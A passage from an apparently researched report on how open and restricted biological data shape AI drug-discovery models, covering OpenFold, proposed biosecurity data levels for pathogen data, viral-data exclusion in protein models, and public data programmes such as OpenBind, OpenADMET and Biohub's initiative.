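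A laboratory has to make a predicted molecule and test whether it binds, and it can keep the new data from that test. A company that uses a model in its own drug projects therefore adds to its private data. Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same loop, in which a better product brings more customers, whose data improves the product again.

Some companies and governments share laboratories. The drug company Johnson & Johnson's JLABS network has given laboratory space to more than 750 companies without conditions, according to pharmaphorum's *AI's promise, biotech's peril*. Its author, Ilya Burkov, argues that governments should treat computing as they treat shared scientific equipment. This would also suit his employer, Nebius, which sells computing to biotech firms.

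Cohen and Layne are more hopeful about groups without laboratories. They expect open data to let AI researchers, including many in poorer countries, contribute to early drug research without buying expensive equipment. This is plausible for developing methods, since anyone can train on the PDB. But taking a drug through trials and approval costs $1 billion to $3 billion and can take ten years or more, so a small group that finds a promising molecule will usually need a rich partner.

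Large companies can share in the gains from open data even when a newcomer makes the discovery. Marta Zanchi, an investor at NINA Capital, told pharmaphorum that many start-ups had first tried to sell their AI technology to drug companies and that this "hasn't really worked very well". Many now take molecules through early development themselves, then look for a drug company to take them into trials.

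The evidence on staff is weaker. Burkov says that people who understand both biology and machine learning are scarce and expensive, but he gives no figures. OpenFold's history suggests that how staff are organised matters as much as their number. When the first AlphaFold won the 2018 protein structure prediction contest, academics in the field outnumbered DeepMind's team by about ten to one. AlQuraishi thought that small, separate laboratories could not compete on a problem of that size and that academics needed better software engineering. OpenFold has since used its members' money to help attract professional engineers, including one from Google.

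AI agents may reduce the need for specialists. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, head of life sciences at the AI company Anthropic, expects that within a few years one person or a small team will be able to run ten or twenty drug programmes with many agents. He is promoting a product that does some of this work. If he is right, small groups will need to hire fewer experts to use open data. However, agents need computing power, so a company with ten times the budget could run ten times as many.

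### Whether incumbents absorb the benefit

AlphaFold is the best example of how open data helps newcomers without requiring them to share what they build. DeepMind was new to protein structure prediction when it trained on the Protein Data Bank and beat academics who had worked on the problem for years. The archive's terms allowed DeepMind to restrict AlphaFold 3 later, but they also allowed other groups to build open alternatives from the same structures.

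Openness widens use. Future Medicine's *How Open Data Is Fueling the AI Drug Discovery Era* reports that more than 50,000 people had downloaded Boltz-2 and that several small software companies had added it to their platforms. These figures don't measure how many users could build a model of their own, but OpenFold's release of predicted structures helped another group build one, OpenDDE.

The objection to open data is that incumbents can use all of it without sharing anything in return. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which publishes data on proteins and the molecules that bind them, openly allows this. Companies can train models on its data and keep their technology proprietary. The consortium hopes they will publish some of their own data too, but doesn't require it.

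Data is nonrival, so an incumbent that uses it leaves no less for others. The newcomer in the worked example is 39% more capable after the release, whatever the incumbent does with the same data. An academic who wants to understand a protein cares about that improvement, while a small company racing Isomorphic to a drug cares more about the gap, and the incumbent is still 2.33 times as capable as the newcomer.

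How concentrated capability is also depends on the gap between the newcomer and the incumbent, because a frontier biological model is by definition close to the best. In this invented example, the newcomer starts at 36% of the incumbent's capability, and the new public data raises it to 43%. With equal computing as well, it reaches 86%, so in this example public data brings a newcomer near the frontier only if it can also get the computing.

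The case for open data is strongest where there are few established competitors. Cohen and Layne report that most drug companies have essentially stopped looking for new antibiotics, because doctors save new ones for resistant infections and sales are therefore low. Diseases that mainly affect poor countries attract little investment for similar reasons. A university group working on these problems gets the full benefit of better public data and faces few rivals with private datasets, though it would still need funding for trials.

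## Which biological data may need to stay restricted

Infectious disease is one of the fields where open data could do the most good, but the argument against openness is also strongest there. A model that can predict how changes to a virus alter its behaviour could help someone design a vaccine or make a more dangerous virus.

### The argument for restriction

Anyone can now rent computing power and download model code, but measuring what a pathogen does still takes a laboratory, money and expertise. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling data may therefore be one of the most effective ways to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They worry most about functional data, which links differences in a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

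Nobody can withdraw data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, but a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the proposal, worries more about small groups and lone actors than about governments, since a government could not easily protect its own people from a pandemic virus. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, she argues that even minor barriers would make a difference, because anyone can currently download such data anonymously.

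*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. But these users were asking a general-purpose chatbot, so the cases are weak evidence of how much open biological datasets would help people like them.

The virologists interviewed in 2025 for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical of both the near-term risks and the near-term benefits of biological AI, though many expected to change their minds as the technology matured. Their doubts weaken both the case for restricting this data and the claim that defenders urgently need AI models trained on it.

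### Five levels of control

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026 by Bloomfield, Pannu and others, proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the safety levels of biological laboratories. The longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives examples for each level, which they describe as preliminary.

| Level | What it covers | Who could use it |
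|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Registered researchers |
| 2 | Functional data on viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Researchers with a verified identity |
| 3 | Functional data on viruses likely to infect humans | Researchers with approval for a particular use |
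| 4 | Functional data on more dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Researchers screened in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code and take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY already does this with the clinical records of 95% of the UK population, according to Pannu. But existing systems of this kind were not built for large AI training runs.

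The rules would apply only to new data, but they would bind companies as well as government-funded scientists. An independent board would write them, and researchers would classify a dataset before collecting it. Officials would have to decide on requests by a deadline, and researchers could appeal. During a serious outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

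Pannu expects the vast majority of biological data to stay at level 0. When her interviewer suggested 99%, she called it "a pretty good guess" but said there were no numbers to base it on, because nobody tracks such datasets comprehensively.

Protein sequences allow a rough check of the 99% figure. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, identified the viral entries in UniRef50, a public collection that keeps one sequence from each group of similar proteins. Proteins from viruses that infect humans made up 0.11% of the entries, while proteins from all viruses, together with similar proteins from other organisms, made up 4.8%. Level 1 would fall between the two, so 99% is plausible for sequences but could be a little high. The share of raw sequence records could be quite different, because laboratories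 have sequenced some viruses many times.

Pannu thinks the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. Level 1 would affect many more, because it could cover any group that determines the structure of a protein from an animal or plant virus. A restriction on 1% of all biological data could still cover most of what a virologist uses.

### Models trained without viral data

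Some developers already leave out viral data voluntarily. Arc excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, not just human viruses, from Evo 2's training data, and the company EvolutionaryScale excluded many viral proteins from the open version of ESM3, its protein-design model. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says both teams wanted to share their models without spreading the ability to design viruses.

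She says Evo 2's performance on viral tasks was effectively random. But Arc did not train a version with the viruses included, so it is unclear how much of this was due to excluding them. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 both with and without viral data. The version without it was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but otherwise performed about as well.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the effect more systematically. They trained models with the same design as Meta's ESM-2 in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Larger models were better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein. The models trained without viral data got 99% of this improvement on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% on viral proteins, with a margin of error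 from 13% to 60%.

Leaving out only the 0.11% of entries from human-infecting viruses made the second-largest model worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins. Error rose almost two thirds as much as it did when the researchers left out the full 4.8%. This supports the idea that narrow restrictions could still matter.

The study has important limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, and most of the loss came from one family of viruses. They also measured skill at predicting viral biology, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

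Exclusion is an incomplete safeguard, which AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

Developers also have to guess which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk. Common rules would provide some guidance. Bloomfield and colleagues also think that controlling the most sensitive data would give developers less reason to keep their models closed. If they are right, restricting a small amount of data could help keep many more models open.

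### What defenders would lose

People who design vaccines and antiviral drugs need much of the same data. In September 2026 the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database opened a pandemic-preparedness collection, which puts all its viral predictions in one place and adds new ones. According to EMBL-EBI, the new work covered the proteins of 2,812 viruses from 23 families relevant to human health. It produced about 8,000 high-confidence predictions of how two proteins fit together, which anyone can use, including companies.

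Researchers had long wanted the database to include viral proteins. It originally lacked them, so a laboratory in Sweden built its own open set of nearly 27,000 models, according to Lund University's *AI powered viral protein models advance global health research*. That set has supplied another 4,681 predicted complexes to the new collection. Viro3D, another open database, covers 85,000 proteins from 4,400 human and animal viruses. Its creators expect it to speed up development of antiviral drugs and vaccines, according to the University of Glasgow's *Scientists launch world’s most comprehensive human virus protein database*.

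A new collection like these would probably fall under level 1, which includes both predicted and measured structures. Registering takes a user only a few minutes, but someone would have to decide which users were legitimate researchers, and Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that the AlphaFold database has more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries.

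Restricting predicted structures also seems to have little benefit. They are derived from other data, so the restriction would mostly affect small laboratories that cannot afford to recompute them. The case for restricting functional measurements is stronger.

Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary broadly favourable to the proposal, applies it to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, others were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

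The proposed exemption for outbreaks is meant to prevent this problem. But the commentary points out that an expert panel would have had to grant it before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and perhaps before the panel had met. An exemption that took effect automatically when a new human virus appeared would avoid that delay, but it would also open the data when officials knew least about the danger.

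An exemption for outbreaks would not help research done between them. Pannu herself notes that vaccine designers knew in 2020 that the spike protein was important because of earlier work on the first SARS virus. Approved researchers could still do such work under the proposal, so the amount of research lost would depend on how many people the approval process rejected or deterred.

Pannu argues that a secure platform could even help defenders by bringing scattered datasets together. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, makes a similar case for managed access, arguing that American biological data is highly siloed and hard to combine. Combining datasets would be useful, but a public archive could also do this for data that doesn't need protection.

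### Data that is already public

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data relevant to protein language models is already in the public domain. The proposed rules would not apply to existing data, so they would do little to limit what a model can learn from the viral sequences available today.

The proposal therefore depends on models learning things from new functional data that they cannot learn from existing sequences. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the US National Academies, reports that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. This gives some reason to think that much of the functional data has yet to be produced. If so, controls could still come in time to matter.

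But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If models can learn enough this way, they say, the levels will need revision. They also want systematic tests of which kinds of data give models which abilities. These tests should come before strict rules on functional data, because without them a government could burden researchers with restrictions that add little safety.

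The rules would also have to be international, since data posted in one country is available everywhere. Pannu is hopeful about this because a pandemic would threaten every country.

### Who could afford to comply

Access rules tend to favour large institutions. Trusted research environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, and Pannu expects universities or large collaborations, not individual researchers, to build them. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees to help cover its running costs. Without that funding, a small group could be allowed to use the data but unable to train a model on it.

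Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can also take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. A large institute can hire staff to handle applications and work on something else while it waits, but a start-up with a year's funding may not be able to. The proposal's deadlines and right of appeal therefore matter most to small groups.

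Academics also have less to gain from a restricted release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, notes that promotion committees have only recently started to value open-source software and mostly don't give similar credit for managed access. Hosting a managed service also costs money for as long as people use it.

Pannu also says that developers who train models on level 3 or 4 data should not release those models publicly. The best models of the most dangerous viruses would therefore stay with a small number of approved groups. In this case, concentrating capability is the purpose of the policy. The danger is that approval would go to the groups with the most money and staff, when it is supposed to depend on legitimate purpose and good security.

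### Datasets that the controls would affect

Most of the datasets in the debate about concentration would stay at level 0 because they aren't pathogen data. They include structures of human proteins with drugs bound to them, measurements of how quickly the liver breaks down a drug, and Tahoe-100M and X-Atlas/Orion, which record gene activity in human cells. Pannu lists virtual cell models among the "clearly good" advances she would like to speed up. Patient records raise privacy problems, which call for different rules.

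Drug companies therefore have little biosecurity reason to withhold the kind of data that five of them used to improve OpenFold3. A company might have structures from antiviral projects that belong at level 1, but it could separate those from the rest.

The models themselves also look mostly low-risk. NTI, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has proposed four risk levels for biological AI tools. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, NTI gives a predictor of protein interactions as an example of the lowest level, where developers would not need to check users. A general co-folding model does a similar job, although one trained on restricted viral data might need a higher rating.

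The main overlap is in the Protein Data Bank, which lets anyone download new structures of viral proteins without registration. If level 1 applied to future structures like these, the archive would need a registration system for part of its collection, and OpenFold could not include them in a training set that anyone can download anonymously. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that leaving these structures out would do little harm to predictions for human proteins, although the results do not cover co-folding models. Predictions for antiviral drugs would probably suffer more.

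## Paying for new public data

Most of the data that drug designers need poses little biosecurity risk, so governments and charities can safely pay for new measurements and publish them. Few companies will pay for data that their competitors can use, so the money usually has to come from elsewhere. Five programmes announced since June 2025 are trying to fund and publish new measurements on a large scale.

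| Programme | What it measures | Who pays, and how much | Release terms | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBind | Structures of proteins with ligands, and binding strength | UK government, up to £8 million | Open | 1,642 binding events by August 2026 |
| Public Data for Health | Many things, including drug properties and tumour markers | OpenAI Foundation, more than $125 million | Broadly accessible | Nearly 150,000 measurements from one grantee, made before the grant |
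| LIGAND-AI | Which small molecules bind which human proteins | EU–industry partnership, more than €60 million | Open | None reported |
| AI BioDesign | How newly designed proteins and genes behave | Fund for Science and Technology, nearly $95 million | Open | None reported |
| Virtual Biology Initiative | How cells respond to change | Biohub, US government and three companies, $1.8 billion including past spending | Open, but company funders get a year's head start | First dataset due around October 2027 |

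### How OpenBind produces structures

OpenBind is the closest public equivalent to the private structures that five drug companies used to improve OpenFold3. The government launched it on 9 June 2025, according to the UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*. The work takes place at Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron in Oxfordshire, which accelerates electrons around a large ring to produce very bright X-rays. It has four steps:

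1. Scientists grow many crystals of one protein and soak each in a different fragment, a molecule much smaller than most drugs.
2. They pass X-rays through each crystal to see whether the fragment has bound, and where.
3. Automated chemistry equipment makes larger molecules based on the fragments that bound.
4. Scientists repeat the crystallography with the larger molecules and measure how tightly they bind.

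Finding conditions in which a protein forms good crystals can take months, but a team only has to do it once per protein. Studying another ligand with the same protein is therefore much cheaper than starting on a new protein.

The team reports binding strength as K_D, which comes from this relationship:

fraction of protein with a ligand bound = L / (L + K_D)

L is the concentration of free ligand. When L equals K_D, half of the protein molecules have a ligand bound, and when L is nine times K_D, 90% do. A lower K_D means tighter binding. With both a structure and a K_D for the same molecule, a model can learn how a change in pose affects binding strength.

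OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, covered a single protein, the 2A protease that enterovirus A71 needs to replicate. The scientists used the equivalent protein from a related virus instead, which differs from the A71 protein in five amino acids, none near the active site. The release contains 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026).

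The second release came in August. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes 717 structures with ligands bound to FatA, an enzyme that plants use to make fatty acids, or RdRp, the enzyme that copies the genomes of the dengue and Zika viruses. The ligands are fragments in 547 of the structures and larger "hits" in the other 170. If governments adopted the five proposed levels of control for biological data, only registered researchers could use new structures of the viral proteins.

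### The goal and the rate so far

The UK government said OpenBind would "eventually" produce more than 500,000 structures and binding measurements over five years, 20 times all the public data from the past half-century. That averages more than 100,000 a year. The whole PDB received a little over 20,000 new structures in 2025.

OpenBind's two releases total 1,642 binding events in just over 14 months, or about 1,400 a year. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) gives 800 measurements in seven months, almost the same rate.

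| | Binding events or structures | Compared with OpenBind's releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBind releases to August 2026 | 1,642 | – |
| Five drug companies' private structures | 20,167 | 12 times as many |
| OpenBind's five-year goal | 500,000 | 305 times as many |

OpenBind would match the five companies' 20,167 structures in under 11 weeks at its planned rate, but would take more than 14 years at its current rate.

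The first year was bound to be slow because the team had to set up its equipment and procedures. Diamond calls it the "foundation phase" and says production will now increase. But even if output doubled every year, OpenBind would have only about 43,000 binding events after five years. To reach 500,000, it would have to roughly quadruple its output every year, to about 1,000 a day in the fifth. OpenBind will very probably miss its goal by a wide margin unless it gets much more money.

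The comparison with the private structures also slightly overstates OpenBind's output, because many of OpenBind's structures contain only fragments. Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) counts 802 binding events in the first release that involve larger molecules and pass basic physical checks. Adding the 170 hits from the second release gives 972, about 5% of the private total. The first release also builds on work by an earlier antiviral project, the ASAP Discovery Consortium.

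### What OpenBind-0 showed

OpenBind released a co-folding model based on OpenFold3, called OpenBind-0, with its August data. OpenBind-0's code, weights, training data and training recipes are public under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its use of OpenFold3 is another early sign that a complete release helps others build models, though not an independent one, since AlQuraishi helps lead both projects.

The OpenBind team trained OpenBind-0 only on PDB structures up to 30 June 2025, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*. They left out OpenBind's own measurements so the new structures could serve as a test. On other recent complexes, the model did about as well as AlphaFold 3.

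The main technical change is chemical steering. A co-folding model of this kind starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them towards a plausible structure. Steering also nudges them away from impossible geometry, such as overlapping atoms. It raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically possible from 48% to 61%, without any new measurements.

Results on OpenBind's own proteins varied widely. For the 2A protease, 92.2% of complexes had at least one correct pose among 25 attempts, and the model's top-ranked pose was correct for 73.8%. For FatA, OpenBind-0 found a correct pose in 25 attempts for 28.2% of complexes, about twice the 14.5% of OpenFold3's second preview. A version of ByteDance's Protenix reached 39.4%. For RdRp, no model exceeded 7.7% on the dengue version or 6.7% on the Zika version.

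On FatA, the models usually found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand. On RdRp, they often chose the wrong pocket or got the pocket's shape wrong, because the protein is flexible and unlike the structures in the training data.

The team also compared OpenBind-0 with OpenFold3's second preview to measure the benefit of nearly four more years of PDB data. OpenBind-0 was better mainly on complexes for which the newer data contained a closer match. Škrinjar and colleagues found a similar result when they compared Boltz-2 with Boltz-1. Both comparisons suggest that ordinary growth of the PDB helps mostly with complexes similar to the new entries, which is a good argument for paying for deliberately chosen structures.

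But new structures don't always help, even when they show the right protein. The team fine-tuned models on fragments bound to each protein, then tested them on larger molecules. Fine-tuning helped with the 2A protease, helped a little with FatA, and made almost no difference for RdRp. Fragments may be too small to teach a model how a drug-sized molecule reshapes a flexible pocket. The five drug companies' 18-point gain came from 20,167 structures across many projects, so a few hundred fragments on one difficult protein were a much harder test of fine-tuning.

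### Public Data for Health and OpenADMET

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, announced its Public Data for Health programme on 15 September 2026. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in initial grants to nonprofits and universities. One grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs. Another, at the University of North Carolina, will study hundreds of tumours to find which targets appear on the surface of cancer cells and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently have to infer these targets from DNA and RNA sequences.

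OpenADMET has produced more so far than any other grantee. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which roughly cover how the body processes a drug and what harm the drug does. By July 2026, OpenADMET had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds, according to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026). The update describes this as more than a tenfold increase in the public data.

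OpenADMET had also solved 184 crystal structures of small molecules bound to PXR, roughly tripling the public total for that protein. PXR senses foreign chemicals and switches on enzymes that break them down, so a drug that binds it can make other drugs wear off too quickly. Chemists at many companies want to avoid drugs that bind PXR, whatever disease they are working on, so public data on it is useful to almost everyone developing drugs.

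Other funders paid for these results. OpenADMET started with a grant from ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research, and later received money from the Gates Foundation and Schrödinger. The OpenAI Foundation's grant came after the July figures, so its effect isn't visible yet.

OpenADMET also runs blind challenges, in which teams predict measurements before the organisers publish them. Each of the two most recent attracted more than 350 groups. Many may have used existing methods, but given the turnout, a lack of data seems to keep more people out of this field than a lack of interest does.

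### LIGAND-AI and AI BioDesign

Unlike OpenBind, which covers a few proteins, LIGAND-AI covers many. The project began in January 2026 under Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), with 18 partners in nine countries (SGC, *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery*, 2026). It is funded through the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the life-science industry. Over five years, it plans to test up to half a million compounds across about 2,000 human proteins (Dellamonica, 2026) and then train models on the results.

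Most of these tests will show no binding, which is useful because the PDB lacks such examples. But a test that only shows whether a molecule binds doesn't reveal its pose, so LIGAND-AI's main dataset will complement new crystal structures rather than replace them.

The Allen Institute's new accelerator, AI BioDesign, measures molecules that don't exist in nature. The institute runs it with the University of Washington and Fred Hutch Cancer Center. The Fund for Science and Technology (2026), a foundation set up by the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is funding it and promises open models, datasets and assays. The Allen Institute will receive $46.1 million, just under half of the money, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026).

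The scientists design DNA sequences, test them together and use a sequencer to find out which worked. GeekWire reports that the sequencer can read millions of designs at once. Each result therefore costs far less than a crystal structure. Failures are also as easy to record as successes, so a model can learn from both.

### The Biohub alliance

Biohub launched the Virtual Biology Initiative in April 2026 to produce data for AI models that predict how cells behave. On 7 October it announced a large expansion with the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) puts the total at $1.8 billion.

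| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Pledged in April: $400 million for new measurement technology and $100 million for research outside Biohub |
| DOE | More than $500 million | Laboratory work, modelling and computing over five years |
| NIH | More than $500 million | The past cost of datasets that already exist |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New technology and datasets |

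About $1.3 billion of the $1.8 billion is for future work, and the October announcement added about $800 million of that. The NIH's part of the total pays for no new measurements, but it still has some value because Biohub will standardise the old datasets for AI training, much as Arc did for its Virtual Cell Atlas.

The new data will include detailed images of the inside of cells, maps of molecular activity in intact tissue, and records of how cells respond when scientists disturb them. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Reuters that current datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions (KSL, *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*). He expects the first dataset in about a year and accurate models within five years.

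The evidence that more data will improve models is mixed. DenAdel and colleagues found that most single-cell models stopped improving after training on a small fraction of a 22-million-cell dataset, which casts doubt on a plan based on trillions. Biohub plans to measure a wider range of conditions and combine several kinds of data, so that result may not apply. Biohub could check by training models on increasingly large samples of its first dataset before it pays for the rest.

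### What a useful measurement costs

These programmes' budgets and targets allow some rough estimates of cost.

| Programme | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBind, if it met its goal with no more money | £8 million ÷ 500,000 | £16 per structure |
| OpenBind so far, if it has spent everything | £8 million ÷ 1,642 | About £4,900 per binding event |
| LIGAND-AI, by protein | €60 million ÷ 2,000 | €30,000 per protein |
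| LIGAND-AI, if it tests every compound on every protein | €60 million ÷ 1 billion | 6 cents per test |
| Virtual Biology Initiative, for a billion cells | $1.3 billion ÷ 1 billion | $1.30 per cell |

No one could produce a new crystal structure for £16. The UK government expected £8 million to cover only part of the project and planned to ask companies and charities to invest as well. It invited Isomorphic Labs, Astex, Apheris and Chai Discovery, among others, to discuss it at 10 Downing Street.

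The figure of £4,900 per structure may be too high, because it includes set-up costs that won't recur and OpenBind may still have money left, or too low if it leaves out a large share of the cost of running Diamond. At that price, a public collection as large as the five companies' 20,167 structures would cost about £99 million, and one of 500,000 structures would cost £2.4 billion. If the price fell by 90%, those totals would fall to about £10 million and £240 million.

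A large drug company or a government could afford £99 million. In the earlier model of a newcomer and an incumbent, adding 20,000 suitable public structures cut the incumbent's data advantage from three times the newcomer's data to 1.67 times. Public funding could therefore realistically close much of the data gap with these five companies, though they could keep adding structures of their own.

Cost per measurement is a poor guide to value, however, because near-duplicate measurements do little to improve a model. OpenBind's data covers only four proteins (counting the dengue and Zika enzymes separately), so it has cost up to £2 million per protein. LIGAND-AI's budget is about €30,000 per protein. A developer improving a general model would probably gain more from a few structures each for 400 proteins than from 400 structures each for four. But somebody working on an antiviral drug for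 enterovirus A71 would want the data on the 699 compounds that bind its protease.

LIGAND-AI's cost per ligand depends on how many compounds bind. If one test in 10,000 found a real ligand, each ligand would cost about €600. OpenADMET's costs are harder to estimate without knowing the size of its grants, but every $1 million spent on its 150,000 measurements would add only about $7 to the cost of each.

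### Who chooses what to measure

Biologists determined most of the structures in the PDB to answer questions about particular proteins. Frank von Delft, who helps lead OpenBind, said at its launch that scientists like him had produced data as a by-product of their research and would now produce the data that AI needs. AlQuraishi said OpenBind would work with OpenFold to choose the molecules and proteins most likely to improve predictive models.

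One way to do this is active learning, in which a model's predictions help decide the next experiment. A simple version would measure the complexes that the model predicts with the least confidence. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that co-folding models' confidence scores are a fairly weak guide to whether a ligand's pose is right, so this method could miss the model's worst errors. Choosing the complexes that differ most from anything in the PDB would avoid this problem, although some would have little medical value.

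OpenBind has so far chosen targets for medical as well as modelling reasons. The first release followed from ASAP's antiviral work, and Diamond Light Source lists COVID-19, malaria, dengue, Zika and cancer among the diseases that future releases should address. A government can easily justify these priorities, because drug companies invest too little in several of these diseases. But OpenBind's data may therefore overlap less with drug companies' private structures, and do less to help a small company compete with them on, say, a popular cancer target.

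The people who choose which data OpenADMET produces are mostly specialists in prediction. Its board includes Pat Walters and James Fraser, who both commented on IsoDDE, and John Chodera, who also helps lead OpenBind. This overlap should help the projects avoid duplicating each other's work, but it also gives a small group of researchers a lot of influence over which public data exists.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses among outside proposals. It looks for scarce data, data that follows biology across several steps, and data that measures something directly instead of through a proxy. These criteria are sensible for finding gaps, but the foundation still has to decide which of the many gaps matter most.

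### When the grants end

Almost all of these programmes last five years. OpenBind is scheduled to run until June 2030, LIGAND-AI ends in 2030, and the DOE's commitment and the Allen accelerator's planned funding run until the autumn of 2031. Several of the largest public sources of new data could therefore shrink within about 18 months of each other.

If funding for new public data ended, the data already released would remain available. OpenBind puts its files on Zenodo, a general archive for research data, so they don't depend on the project's own website. But new public structures would stop appearing while drug companies continued to make their own, so the companies' lead would start to grow again.

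Governments find it easier to pay for new facilities than to pay for running them. The UK government's Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme offers grants of £1 million to £9 million for AI datasets and automated laboratories. The first round has only £9 million, but the government hopes to spend up to £160 million over four years. Grants cover building a dataset and limited initial running costs, but not ongoing operation. A project like OpenBind could use a grant to buy equipment, but would then need another funder for crystals, chemicals and staff.

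Open software has a similar problem. Developers often cannot keep a project going on minimal funding, so it gradually fades, according to a Drug Discovery Online (2026) report from a March 2026 event on open science. Long-term public funding can work, as it has for the PDB, which has operated for 55 years. Its costs are limited because other grants pay for most of the experiments, and the archive pays only to check and store the results.

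### AI companies and their founders as funders

Much of the new money comes from AI companies or people close to them. Biohub's co-founder Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which now also funds the initiative. Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs get one year of exclusive access to data before Biohub publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). Rives defended this as necessary to get companies to take part.

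He also said the government-funded work would carry no such restriction. If the embargo applies only to data the companies pay for, it covers at most $300 million of the $1.3 billion in future spending, or 23%.

The advantage from a one-year embargo should shrink as the public data accumulates. If the companies fund the same amount of data every year, after t years they have t years' worth and everyone else has t − 1. They have twice as much data as everyone else after two years, and 1.25 times as much after five. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, and all else being equal, their models would be 23% more capable than others' after two years and 7% more capable after five.

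A year can still matter a great deal in drug development. A company that finds a promising target in the data could start work on it, and perhaps file patents, before competitors see the data. Celera's experience also suggests that even short restrictions can have lasting effects. But Celera restricted data that the public project would soon have produced anyway, whereas some of Biohub's data might not exist without the companies' $300 million.

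Isomorphic will benefit from several of these projects. It is a partner in OpenBind and can train IsoDDE on the project's structures as soon as they are public. It will also have early access to Biohub's data. It doesn't have to publish its model or its private data in return. Smaller companies benefit too. Genesis Molecular AI, for example, used OpenBind's first release to test its closed model, Pearl, and advertise the results.

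The funders may have the most influence through their choice of fields. OpenBind and LIGAND-AI together have roughly $80 million to study how small molecules bind to proteins. The Virtual Biology Initiative has about 16 times as much to study cells, yet the evidence that more data would improve models is stronger for binding than for cells. A public funder that mainly wanted to spread the ability to build good models would probably divide the money more evenly.

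Companies might also accept a grant instead of a head start. The UK grants programme will normally pay up to half the cost of a dataset that a company intends to profit from, and up to 70% if the project needs the extra money and the company guarantees broad access. Taxpayers would pay more under this arrangement than under Biohub's, but small laboratories might not have to wait a year for the data.

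## Policies for data that companies already hold

Making new public measurements does not release the structures that companies already hold. Copying an existing structure costs very little compared with solving a new one, so the owner's main loss from opening private data is its advantage over competitors. Some policies pay the owner for that loss or delay release until the loss is small, and a few require release without doing either.

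### Deposit rules

In the PDB's early years, many crystallographers published papers about a structure without sharing the positions of its atoms. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines that asked authors to deposit their data, and over the following decade the main journals and public funders made this a condition of publication or funding. At first authors could keep the positions private for a year after publication, but leading journals ended that option in the late 1990s.

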